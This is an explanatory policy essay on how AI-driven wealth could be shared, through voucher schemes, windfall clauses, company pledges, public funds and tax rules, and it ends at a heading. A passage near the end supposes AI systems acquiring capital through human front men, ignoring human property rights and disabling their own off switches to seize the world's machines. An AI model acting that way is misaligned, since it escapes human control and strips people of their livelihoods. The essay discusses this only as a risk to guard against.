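From October 1992, the Russian government gave nearly every citizen, almost 150 million people including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange the voucher for shares in a state company, put it into an investment fund, or sell it for cash. The programme's designers allowed sales because they wanted large investors to build up stakes and force managers to run companies better.

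Consumer prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, and many families sold their vouchers cheaply because they needed food. Others put their vouchers in investment funds, some of which collapsed or turned out to be frauds. Managers and workers could buy shares in their own companies on special terms. By the end of the programme in 1994, they held a majority of the shares in most of these companies, and managers often ended up in control.

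People who sell their shares early can lose most of what those shares would eventually be worth. Suppose 100 people each receive a share that will eventually be worth $1,000, and 70 of them need cash now and sell for $200 each. The buyer pays $14,000 for shares that will be worth $70,000, and the sellers receive none of the later dividends. People who had lost their wages to AI would be under similar pressure to sell.

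A ban on selling shares would not have been enough to make the Russian scheme work. Many people who kept their shares received little, because managers could divert the profits and small shareholders had no practical way to stop them. Most of the great Russian fortunes came from sources other than the vouchers. Several of the biggest came from a separate programme in 1995, in which the government gave a few bankers stakes in oil and metals companies in return for loans.

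If a government restricts sales, it has to restrict loans as well. Otherwise, someone entitled to $824 a year for life could sign the payments over to a lender, who might offer about $8,000 at an interest rate of 10%. Altman would ban people from selling, pledging or borrowing against their future distributions, but he would let them do what they like with the money and shares they have already received. Russia issued its vouchers only once, whereas under Altman's plan someone who sold this year's shares would get more next year, and people born after the scheme began would get theirs when they reached 18.

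Altman's rule wouldn't keep ownership from concentrating, since rich savers could buy each year's shares from poorer people. A stricter version would give everyone one share in a common fund. They would receive dividends but couldn't sell the share, and it would expire when they died. This would keep ownership equal, but nobody could raise money from their share in an emergency, so the scheme would work better alongside public healthcare or a cash payment.

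## Using voluntary pledges by AI companies

An AI company can promise, on its own, to give away part of its profits or shares. Unlike a public fund, which needs a legislature to act or companies to cooperate with the government, such a pledge needs no new law. The money can also go abroad, but the company usually writes the terms and may be able to change them.

### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit early to donating part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The donation depends on profits as a share of world output, so inflation alone can't trigger it. The paper's example schedule works like income tax brackets.

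| Part of the company's yearly profit, as a share of world output | Fraction donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit, which would give 10 billion people about $49 each.

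World output last year was $118 trillion, according to the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. At that level of output, a company would owe nothing until its yearly profit passed $118 billion, and would owe only $10.6 billion on a profit of $1.18 trillion.

### Why a company might sign, and how it might escape

A company that signs early gives up money it will probably never have. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and would then owe $488 billion a year forever. Discounting at about 10% a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million. A rate of exactly 10% gives closer to $1 billion. Even that is a one-time cost, whereas the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $447 million in that year alone. In return, the company improves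 its reputation and may avoid a harsher political response if AI puts many people out of work.

The low expected cost also makes the clause easier to defend in court. American directors have to act in the company's interests, but judges give them wide latitude over donations and assess a decision by what the directors knew at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked reasonable then and later earned him $5.3 billion before tax.

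Both arguments weaken as the windfall gets closer. If the same company had a 20% chance of reaching that profit within ten years, the expected cost would be about $376 billion. The cheapest time for today's leading companies to sign has probably passed.

A signatory could also try to shift its profits. If the company in the example split into two sister companies earning $2.5 trillion each, neither would reach the 20% bracket, and together they would owe $45 billion instead of $488 billion. The contract would therefore have to count the profits of all companies under common ownership. It would also have to name someone with the right to sue, since humanity can't. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting would close some loopholes, but they doubt that the clause alone could stop a company determined to break its pledge.

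Companies that don't sign a pledge can reinvest the share of profit that signatories donate. Suppose two equal companies earn 20% a year on their capital and reinvest everything, except that one donates a tenth of its profit. The donor grows 18% a year instead of 20%, and after 20 years its rival is 40% larger. The schedule mostly avoids this disadvantage during the race to develop AI, because companies owe almost nothing until they are already enormous.

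Some critics would rather have elected governments tax the windfall and spend it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall, but they think persuading individual companies is easier than passing a dramatic tax reform. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way. No leading AI company is known to have signed such a clause.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. In 2019 its founding nonprofit set up a company to raise money and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit.

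OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, when it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit with a social purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion at the time, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. It is also entitled to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

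The Foundation can benefit from this stake much sooner than it could have from the cap, but it may have given up a lot if returns are extremely high. If every investor had faced a cap of 100 times, the nonprofit would have received more than 26% of the returns once they passed about 135 times the investment, and 90% at 1,000 times. The right to additional shares might make up part of the difference.

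OpenAI had to negotiate conditions for this change with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities. It had earlier planned to end the nonprofit's control as well, but dropped that plan after talks with them.

At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake would be worth $325 billion, though new share issues have probably diluted the stake. According to Boston 25 News, the Foundation committed $1 billion to grants earlier this year. That is about 0.3% of the $325 billion.

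### Anthropic's fund

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations" among the fund's possible uses, and gives AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem it could address.

Anthropic went public a month later. Mint reports that the company issued 846,840,960 shares to the fund, just under 5% of the total, which suggests that stockholders approved the plan. The shares were worth $75 billion at the 20 November closing price of $88.91 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

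The board can add up to 2% more for each 50% rise in the company's value. The baseline is the $83 offer price, so the first increase could come at $124.50, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The later steps are less clear because Mint describes successive rises of 50%, while UA.News measures each rise against the offer price. If the share price rose tenfold, Mint's version would allow five increases and a stake of up to 15%, while UA.News' version would allow 18 increases and a stake of up to 41%.

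The board could also decline every increase, whereas payments under a windfall clause would rise automatically. A fixed 5% stake would be worth more than the clause until yearly profits passed about 1.3% of world output, or $1.5 trillion today, after which the clause would be worth more.

The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns, so the public receives nothing until the fund gives something away. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Boston 25 News that the announcement was more a statement of intent than an action. A private foundation of this size would have to spend about $3.8 billion a year and publish its tax returns, but an LLC doesn't have to do either. The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of "playing games" by seeking public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure.

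The structure has one advantage for sharing income. Mittendorf notes that an LLC can make payments to individuals that an ordinary charity could not, so the fund could pay something like a basic income. Anthropic gets no tax deduction until the shares reach a public charity. The company has promised to publish a report on its public benefit work and, in the coming months, details of the fund's governance, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the pledge but wants to see evidence before getting excited.

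Control of the board therefore matters. Zinner explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors, while the founders have enough votes to elect the other three. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

The seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Mint reports that these pledges are not binding. Employees may have pledged another $23 billion, which Anthropic would match with about $53 billion, according to estimates in UA.News. The employees choose the causes, and much of the money will probably go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism,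 a movement that favours charities with measurable results. Those donations may do a lot of good, but they wouldn't replace lost wages.

### SpaceX shares for American children

Musk responded to Anthropic's announcement by recommending that it give the shares directly to the public. The next day he promised a SpaceX share to "every kid in America" (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public*). On 25 November he and SpaceX doubled the offer to two shares per child, worth about $18 billion in total (Berkowitz, 2026, *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*). SpaceX plans to put one new share into each child's Trump Account in December, and Musk plans to add one of his own in June 2027, when he is free to transfer it.

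At $127.44 a share, each child would get about $255. Musk has also vowed to give a share every year, according to *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'* (Lin, 2026). At a constant price, a child who received one a year from birth to age 17 would end up with shares worth about $2,300.

Other shareholders will pay for part of the gift because, as Lin points out, SpaceX's new shares dilute their holdings. Seventy million new shares would add about 0.5% to the 13.5 billion outstanding, which would cost someone with $10,000 of SpaceX stock about $52.

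It is also unclear how many children will benefit. The White House counts almost 70 million accounts, but SpaceX promised shares only to "currently active" ones, and sources disagree about which accounts are active. CBS News' *Elon Musk and SpaceX pledge two shares per U.S. child* says parents have to claim an account to activate it, while IBTimes UK's *Not Every US Child Qualifies for Elon Musk's SpaceX Shares* reports that tax officials already treat automatically created accounts as active. Families claimed fewer than 1% of 60 million automatically created accounts in the first week (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Trump Says Musk Is Giving SpaceX Stock To Millions Of Kids*). If only those claimed accounts counted, SpaceX's half of the gift would shrink from about $8.9 billion to less than $80 million. SpaceX also warned that its plan might need outside approvals and that readers should not rely on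 it too heavily.

According to Quinn, in *Musk Doubles SpaceX Share Offer to US Kids*, families have to keep the shares for five years or until the end of the year in which the child turns 17, whichever comes first. This rule prevents hasty sales like those that followed Russia's voucher scheme.

### Five questions to ask about a pledge

To judge a pledge, it helps to ask whether it is binding, who can change it, who chooses the recipients, what it is worth per person, and whether it reaches people outside the company's country. For the OpenAI and Anthropic pledges, the table divides the full value of each by a world population of 8.3 billion, as if it were all given away at once.

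| Pledge | Binding? | Who can change it? | Who chooses recipients? | Value per person | Reaches other countries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Yes, if a company signs | Whoever the contract allows | Undecided | $49 a year in the example | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | The Foundation owns the shares | Its board, overseen by state officials | Its board | $39 | Possibly |
| Anthropic's fund | The fund has the shares, but Anthropic owns the fund | Anthropic | Anthropic | $9 | Possibly |
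| Anthropic founders' pledges | No | Each founder | Each founder | $13 | Possibly |
| SpaceX shares | Not clearly, until the transfer | SpaceX and Musk, until the transfer | Nobody, apart from the eligibility rules | $255 per child | Hardly, as children need a US Social Security number |

Musk's plan has the simplest way of choosing recipients, and once a share is in a child's account, the company no longer controls it. But a billionaire's child gets as much as a poor child, and adults who lose their jobs get nothing.

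Anthropic's fund could concentrate on those adults. If it paid out 4% a year, it would distribute about $3 billion. That would be $21,000 for each of the 142,393 job cuts that American employers blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2026, but only $1,000 for each of the 3 million people out of work in Dynan and colleagues' third scenario. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that identifying the people AI has affected may be harder than paying them. She thinks such payments should add to unemployment insurance and retraining, not replace them.

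All of these pledges rely partly on the goodwill of rich people. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told AsiaOne that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes, though he sees reasons for AI donors to act more urgently. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. OpenAI gave up its profit cap when it wanted to raise far more money from investors. Anthropic could make its promise harder to abandon by transferring the fund's shares to an independent trust, setting a minimum yearly payout and making the 2% increases automatic. It would then lose some of the flexibility it wanted from an LLC.

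## Making the claim secure: property rights and political power

A later government or the owners of the machines may want to stop a payment that people rely on. How easily they can stop it depends on the legal form of the claim and on how much power people keep once nobody needs their work.

### What can cancel each kind of claim

| Legal form | Example | What can cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget item | Alaska's dividend | Legislators vote for less, or the governor vetoes it |
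| Benefit set by statute | US Social Security pensions | A new law |
| Constitutional right | The principal of Alaska's fund | An amendment, or a court that reads the right narrowly |
| Shares held by a public fund | Norway's oil fund | A law that spends the fund or redirects its payouts |
| Shares in a person's own name | An ordinary brokerage account | Compulsory purchase, a special tax, or the owner's decision to sell |

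A statutory benefit continues when the legislature deadlocks, while a payment that needs a new vote every year ends. The statutory benefit is therefore safer, but recipients still don't have a property right in it. In Flemming v. Nestor (1960), the US Supreme Court let the government stop the pension of a deported man who had worked under Social Security for 19 years. The Court held that workers have no accrued property right in their benefits, so Congress can change them. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Court required officials to give welfare recipients a hearing before ending their benefits. A hearing protects an individual recipient from a mistake, but it doesn't stop Congress from cutting everyone's payment.

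A right to the payment in the US Constitution would be much harder to remove, but also hard to add. Either change would normally need the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 of the 50 states, so any 13 states could block it.

Even an account in a person's own name isn't completely safe. In 2010 Hungary's government told about 3 million people to hand their private pension savings to the state or stop earning state pension rights. Nearly all of them handed the savings over.

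### Why Alaska's dividend shrank

For over thirty years, a formula in state law set Alaska's dividend automatically. In 2016, during a budget crisis, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, cutting each payment from more than $2,000 to $1,022, according to the Juneau Empire. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued.

They lost in the state's supreme court in 2017. Alaska's constitution bars legislators from reserving revenue for a special purpose. The 1976 amendment exempted royalties paid into the fund, but the court held that the exemption didn't cover income paid out of it. Its ruling, published by FindLaw, makes that income subject to the normal budget process, including the governor's veto. Wielechowski complained that governors and legislators could now ignore a law that required them to pay.

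Alaska's legislators have repeatedly set the dividend below the amount given by the formula. In April 2026 a state House committee proposed about $3,800, which would have required three quarters of both chambers to approve a withdrawal from savings. The full House chose $1,500 instead, according to KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). Nearly 600,000 residents ultimately got $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026)). Keithley (2026), who campaigns against the cuts, calculates in *The Friday column* that the formula would have paid about $3,900. He puts the total shortfall at $1.8 billion, though a gap of $2,700 for each of 600,000 people comes to $1.6 billion.

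Legislators had serious reasons for the cuts. Bert Stedman, co-chair of the Senate finance committee, said that schools were falling apart and asked whether people would rather have a school or a large cheque. The Senate president pointed out that the fund pays for most general state spending, which spares residents an income or sales tax. KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026) quotes both and reports that economists liken the cuts to a regressive tax. A loss of $2,700 is 13.5% of a $20,000 income but only 1.35% of a $200,000 income.

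Alaskans lost most of their dividend while they still had jobs and votes. The state constitution protected the fund's principal, which has survived, but not the payout. A national fund modelled on Alaska's would need constitutional protection for both.

A similar cut after full automation would reduce a $12,000 payment to about $3,700, and recipients would have no wages to fall back on. Voters would probably resist such a cut much harder than Alaskans have, so Alaska's experience may overstate the danger that an ordinary democratic legislature would cut the payment.

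### From philanthropy to machines with an off switch

Philanthropy ranks lowest on Trammell and Ho's scale because it gives citizens no control over capital. Rich owners might all donate every year because each expects the others to stop cooperating with anyone who doesn't. A quarrel or a new deal among the owners could end the donations, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on philanthropy.

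Under UBI, citizens can protect their claim by voting for a government that can tax and regulate companies operating in its territory. A public fund also makes the state a shareholder, so it can vote on company decisions and collect dividends wherever the company moves. Under universal basic capital (UBC), citizens vote their own shares and receive the dividends directly, so a hostile government can't cancel the payments just by leaving them out of the budget.

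At the top of the scale, each citizen owns particular machines and has a switch that can shut them down or even destroy them. The switch would replace the strike, and citizens would lose income while their machines were off, just as strikers lose wages. Suppose citizens' machines produce half of all output, with each citizen's machines producing an equal share. If a fifth of citizens switch theirs off, output falls by a tenth. Trammell and Ho use the idea mainly to illustrate the far end of the scale, and they acknowledge that badly designed switches would pose immense risks. For example, a hacker who took control of them could stop the food supply.

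The ranking isn't strict. A democratic fund that uses its votes aggressively might give people more influence than they would have as millions of small shareholders who never coordinate. Personal shares without votes would provide income but little control.

If widespread share ownership keeps a small group from dominating the country, the government has a reason to distribute shares directly rather than rely on people to buy them with a cash UBI. Someone who buys shares also protects her neighbours, who pay nothing, so people would buy too few. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protected everyone from oppression.

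### Property rights protect large fortunes too

A law that stops the government from seizing a citizen's only share also protects a founder's billion shares. If the United States made all property untouchable today, it would protect the half of American stocks that the richest 1% own along with everyone else's savings. But if it weakened property rights enough to redistribute those stocks easily, a later government could easily take them back from their new owners.

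One option is to spread ownership first and strengthen property rights afterwards. Another is to protect a basic holding, such as one share per person in a common fund, more strongly than larger holdings. Trammell hopes governments could redistribute income from capital without weakening personal rights in general, because people regard that income as less deserved than wages, especially when the capital is inherited.

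A UBI paid from taxes avoids seizing anyone's shares, but it leaves the owners with the means and a motive to shrink it. Growiec and colleagues expect them to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than capital income. Such a change might attract little attention. If capital income grew 20% a year and the payment only 18%, a payment that started at 10% of capital income would fall to 7.1% of it after 20 years and 4.3% after 50.

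### US law on a forced transfer of shares

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. It doesn't have to compensate people for taxes, as the Supreme Court repeated in Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District (2013). A plan like Sanders's, which would take half of each large AI company's stock, would therefore depend heavily on whether judges considered it a tax.

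If courts ruled that a compulsory transfer of shares was a taking, the government would normally owe the owners the shares' full market value, which would be $7 trillion for shares worth that much.

Opponents would probably cite Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015). A federal programme had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop to keep prices up. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though growers might receive some of the proceeds. Like the raisin programme, a demand for half of a company's shares targets a particular asset instead of a sum of money.

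Defenders would reply that the bill imposes a tax and merely specifies how companies pay it. Their case would probably be stronger if companies could pay the same value in cash instead. Many loss-making companies would still choose to pay in shares.

But the Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, other than an income tax, among the states by population. Suppose two states have equal populations, and residents of one own $900 billion of AI stock while residents of the other own $100 billion. To raise $500 billion with a direct tax on this stock, Congress would have to collect $250 billion from each state. The rate would be about 28% in the first state and 250% in the second, which is impossible.

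Judges might avoid this problem by treating the levy as a tax on doing business as a large AI company. In Flint v. Stone Tracy Co. (1911), the Supreme Court upheld a federal tax on corporations as a tax on doing business in corporate form. The Court hasn't settled whether Congress can tax people's holdings or gains on assets they haven't sold. In Moore v. United States (2024), it upheld a one-time tax on Americans who owned shares in certain foreign companies, based on profits the companies had earned but not distributed. The majority explicitly left the broader question open.

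An agreement with the company is legally safer. In 2008 the government received a stake of nearly 80% in the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan. Starr International, a large shareholder, sued. The trial judge ruled that the government had exceeded its powers but awarded no damages, and in 2017 an appeals court threw out the challenge because the claim belonged to AIG, not to its shareholders. Ordinary taxes on profits carry even less legal risk, but they don't change who owns the shares.

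### Whether people keep their power without work

These legal protections depend on officials obeying the law. Several writers fear that officials will have less reason to obey it once they no longer need ordinary people.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, try to explain why the rich gave votes to people who would then tax them. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% by 1927. In their account, elites feared revolution. They could promise poor people money when a revolt looked likely, but everyone knew the money would stop when the danger passed. Extending the vote made the promise believable, because poor people could then set taxes themselves.

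In their model, a poor person has an income of her own, y, and elites can afford to give her at most T a year. The threat of revolt appears each year with probability q, and people value next year's money at β times this year's. In a year when revolt is possible, a promise to pay only in such years is worth, as a yearly average:

y + T × [1 − β(1 − q)]

Suppose y and T are both $10,000, β is 0.9, and a successful revolt would give each poor person $15,000 a year. If the threat appears in one year in five, the promise is worth $12,800, so people will revolt unless they get the vote, which is worth $20,000. If it appears in four years in five, the promise is worth $18,200 and the elites can keep power by paying. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) notes that Chancellor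 Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the party whose supporters he was trying to win over.

The same paper cites research showing that European countries between 1820 and 1938 tended to extend the vote when signs of a revolutionary threat increased. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also mattered, especially in extending the vote to women.

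If robots could defeat any revolt, the elites in this model would have no reason to offer money or votes. But people in today's democracies already have the vote, and the model assumes that nobody can take it away, so they would keep setting taxes even after revolt became impossible. The pessimists therefore also need to argue that the right to vote depends on people remaining useful.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens. Governments now need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police, and they rely on most people obeying the law without being forced. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did all this work, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily, and better surveillance could let it stop protests before they began. Elections might continue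 while politicians relied on AI systems to write and interpret laws that voters couldn't follow.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the problem The Intelligence Curse, after the "resource curse" that often leaves people poor in countries rich in oil or minerals. They argue that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because those people bring in money or can threaten the organisations' power. Governments that lived off AI companies would gain little by paying for schools or a welfare state. A country that taxed those companies to fund a UBI might also fall behind rivals that didn't. Drago and Laine suggest watching how much governments depend on corporate taxes as a warning sign. These taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022.

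Against this, Trammell and Ho point to the support that rich countries already give elderly and disabled people. They also explain how owners could keep one another paying taxes. Each owner's taxes help pay for courts that punish tax cheats, so no single owner can safely stop paying. This works less well if a few owners hold nearly everything, since they could agree to stop together.

Comparisons between democracies suggest that politics matters a great deal. *Crisis without Collapse* gives OECD figures for 2019, which are not comparable with the US Gini coefficient of 0.42 that Trammell uses.

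| Country | Gini before taxes and transfers | Gini afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.505 | 0.395 |
| United Kingdom | 0.508 | 0.366 |
| Finland | 0.512 | 0.273 |

Inequality before redistribution is almost identical, but Finland removes more than twice as much of it as the United States does. All three economies rely on human workers, so the need for workers alone can't explain the difference. The figures can't show whether Finland's system would survive if that need disappeared.

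Trammell adds that democracies should find redistribution easier after full automation, because they will no longer have to let people keep much of their income to encourage hard work. He also argues that people who aren't needed to run the economy can still have power because they can disrupt it. He suggests that a society without work could deliberately create new sources of power, just as people could stay fit by going to the gym when physical work declined.

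The difficulty is giving everyone enough power to be heard without letting any one person cause a disaster. If every one of 340 million Americans could release a dangerous virus and one in ten million wanted to, 34 people would try. A power that works only when many people use it together, like the off switches, would be much safer.

### Evidence from oil states

Governments funded by oil need their citizens less than most do, so they offer a partial test of how governments treat people they don't depend on. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each country had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell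 only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor.

A government that doesn't need its people's taxes may still look after them. But Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of Oman and most Gulf monarchies to rulers' fear of revolt. This supports the pessimists' view of where power comes from. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and armed drones to remove that fear. They also point out that rulers who give in to a threat can return to repression later.

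Democracy seems to offer better protection. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the best-known example. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) warns that democratic governments could become unstable if workers own little of the capital, and gives Norway's fund as a counterexample. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and an active press, long before it found oil.

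Alaska's government, which relies mainly on investment income and collects no personal income tax, has also stayed democratic.

Neither place shows what happens when people are no longer needed. Oil provides only about 30% of Norway's government revenue, and in every oil state people still run the ministries and serve in the army. The evidence gives some reason to expect strong democracies to keep paying, and strong reason to fix weak institutions before the money arrives. The best time for workers to demand constitutional protection or ownership shares is before machines replace them, when they have the most bargaining power.

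### When ownership itself fails

A share certificate is useless if nobody enforces it. The table compares the schemes in four situations.

| Situation | UBI | Public fund | Personal shares | Machines with off switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners control the government, but courts still work | Easy to cut | Payout easy to cut unless the constitution protects it | Safer, but managers may withhold dividends | Safer |
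| Owners seize power by force | Fails | Fails | Fails | Might deter them |
| AI systems own capital and obey the law | Works if the government taxes them | Works, but owns a shrinking share | Works, but people own a shrinking share | Works, but people own a shrinking share |
| AI systems ignore human ownership | Fails | Fails | Fails | Probably fails |

The owners of AI capital might not need to break any law to reduce other people's income from it. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's demand for computing has concentrated capital and given technology companies more reason to seek influence over regulators. Owners with enough influence could get a UBI cut in an ordinary budget. If millions of people held shares in their own names, taking those shares would be more conspicuous, and the shareholders could sue. But unless courts stopped them,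 owners could leave people with their shares and still divert the profits, as managers did in Russia.

If a small group controlled a robotic army, it could ignore both courts and voters, and control of the robots might matter more than ownership of shares. *The Intelligence Curse* gives an ancient parallel. Bronze was so scarce that only a small warrior elite could have the best weapons, which let it dominate everyone else. When iron made it possible to arm whole armies, power became less concentrated. Off switches would help only if the group couldn't disable them first or build enough machines without them. Several independent bodies could also share command of the robots, so that no single official or company could use them against the public.

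Growiec and colleagues describe several ways AI systems could come to own capital. Companies might let AI systems manage their own earnings because rivals that did so grew faster. The law might recognise AI systems as persons, or they might act through human front men. A ban on AI ownership would stop open ownership but could miss ownership through front men.

Suppose AI systems own 1% of all capital at the start, and their capital grows 20% a year while human-owned capital grows 10%. People would still own 56% of all capital after 50 years, but less than 2% after 100. By then, human-owned capital would have grown nearly 14,000-fold, so personal shares or a public fund could still pay generously. But AI systems might outbid people for land and energy, which Kulveit and colleagues fear could make even necessities unaffordable. In this example, a yearly tax of about 8% on AI-owned capital would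 keep the AI systems' share constant, and the government could use the money for a UBI. Common ownership of land would also let people collect the higher rents.

Sufficiently capable AI systems might stop respecting human property rights, perhaps after a conflict over scarce resources. People would then receive only what the systems allocated to them, possibly nothing. Growiec and colleagues conclude that redistribution policies would become irrelevant in this case, and they assume in the rest of their analysis that humanity avoids it. No legal arrangement could protect a basic income, and systems able to seize the world's machines could probably also disable their own off switches. People would have to protect the income beforehand by keeping AI systems under human control.

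## Dealing with capital flight and countries that own little AI

A government can share only the income it can collect. Owners who dislike a tax can build their next data centre in another country, and most countries have no leading AI company to tax.

### Why capital moves more easily than people

People care much more about where they live than about where their investments are. Trammell thinks this is probably the main reason governments tax income from capital more lightly than wages.

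In his example, an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax on capital, and she puts all new investment into the other. If she earns a return of r a year and reinvests it all, and nothing wears out, the low-tax country has this many times as much capital as the other after t years:

2(1 + r)^t − 1

At a return of 5%, the ratio reaches 2 to 1 after about eight years, slightly sooner than the decade Trammell estimates. At a return of 100%, it passes 2 to 1 in about seven months and reaches 3 to 1 by the end of the first year.

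Depreciation speeds this up, because she can also move the money she would have spent on replacements. The old rule of thumb was that capital lost 5 to 10% of its value a year, but Trammell cites an estimate of 30% for the graphics chips that run AI. Suppose the investor has $100 million of these chips in each country and earns 5% after depreciation. A year later, the chips in each country are worth $70 million. If she invests the $60 million of replacement money and her $10 million of profit in the low-tax country, she will have $140 million of chips there and $70 million in the high-tax country.

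| Return after depreciation | Yearly depreciation | Time until the ratio is 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 8.3 years |
| 5% | 10% | 2.6 years |
| 5% | 30% | 1 year |
| 100% | None | 7 months |

Few owners would move everything over a small difference in tax, so these times are the shortest possible. Today the need for workers also slows owners down. A tax haven with 60,000 residents can't staff many factories, but robots could run factories almost anywhere with power and reliable courts. Trammell adds that companies might eventually put machines in international waters or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

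Large countries can currently punish havens without much harm to their own economies. In 2010, the United States threatened a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that hid American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Punishing a haven would be harder if it became an economic power. If a haven started with 1% of the world's capital, and its capital grew 50% a year while capital elsewhere grew 10%, it would have more than half of the world's capital after 15 years.

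Benzell and Ye (2024), in *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, simulated what happens when one country introduces a UBI on its own. They divided the world into 17 regions, let capital move freely between them, and had AI raise capital's share of American income to 60% by 2060. When the country paid for the UBI by raising its corporate tax, so much business left that every group there was worse off. A $5,000 UBI paid for by a tax on consumption or a progressive income tax made low-skilled Americans considerably better off and lowered GDP by only 2 to 3% by 2050.

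### Taxing companies where their customers are

The consumption tax did better partly because customers don't move abroad when machines do. Governments have tried to apply the same idea to corporate profits through Pillar One, a plan that came out of talks at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. According to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, the plan covers the part of a large multinational's profit that exceeds 10% of its revenue. Countries where the company's customers live could tax a quarter of that excess profit.

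Suppose an AI company has revenue of $100 billion and profit of $40 billion, and a tenth of its revenue comes from France. Its profit exceeds the threshold by $30 billion, so its customers' countries could tax $7.5 billion of that, and France's share would be $750 million. At a rate of 25%, France would collect $187.5 million, or less than $3 per resident.

Pillar One has stalled, mainly because of American objections. The G7 expects a progress report on taxing the digital economy by the end of this year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026). In October, countries in the talks asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work (Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*).

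The United Nations is negotiating a separate tax convention. Bajpai (2026), in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, describes it as an attempt to give developing countries more say, with a protocol on cross-border services, including digital ones. Negotiators are due to finish by mid-2027, but the United States left the talks in February 2025. Eurodad, which campaigns for the treaty, credits African governments with the most ambitious proposals in *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations* and accuses European ones of trying to empty the text of content. It also argues that American companies will have to follow the rules of any country where they want to do business. That is true of large markets, but a company could stop serving a small one.

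### The global minimum tax in 2026

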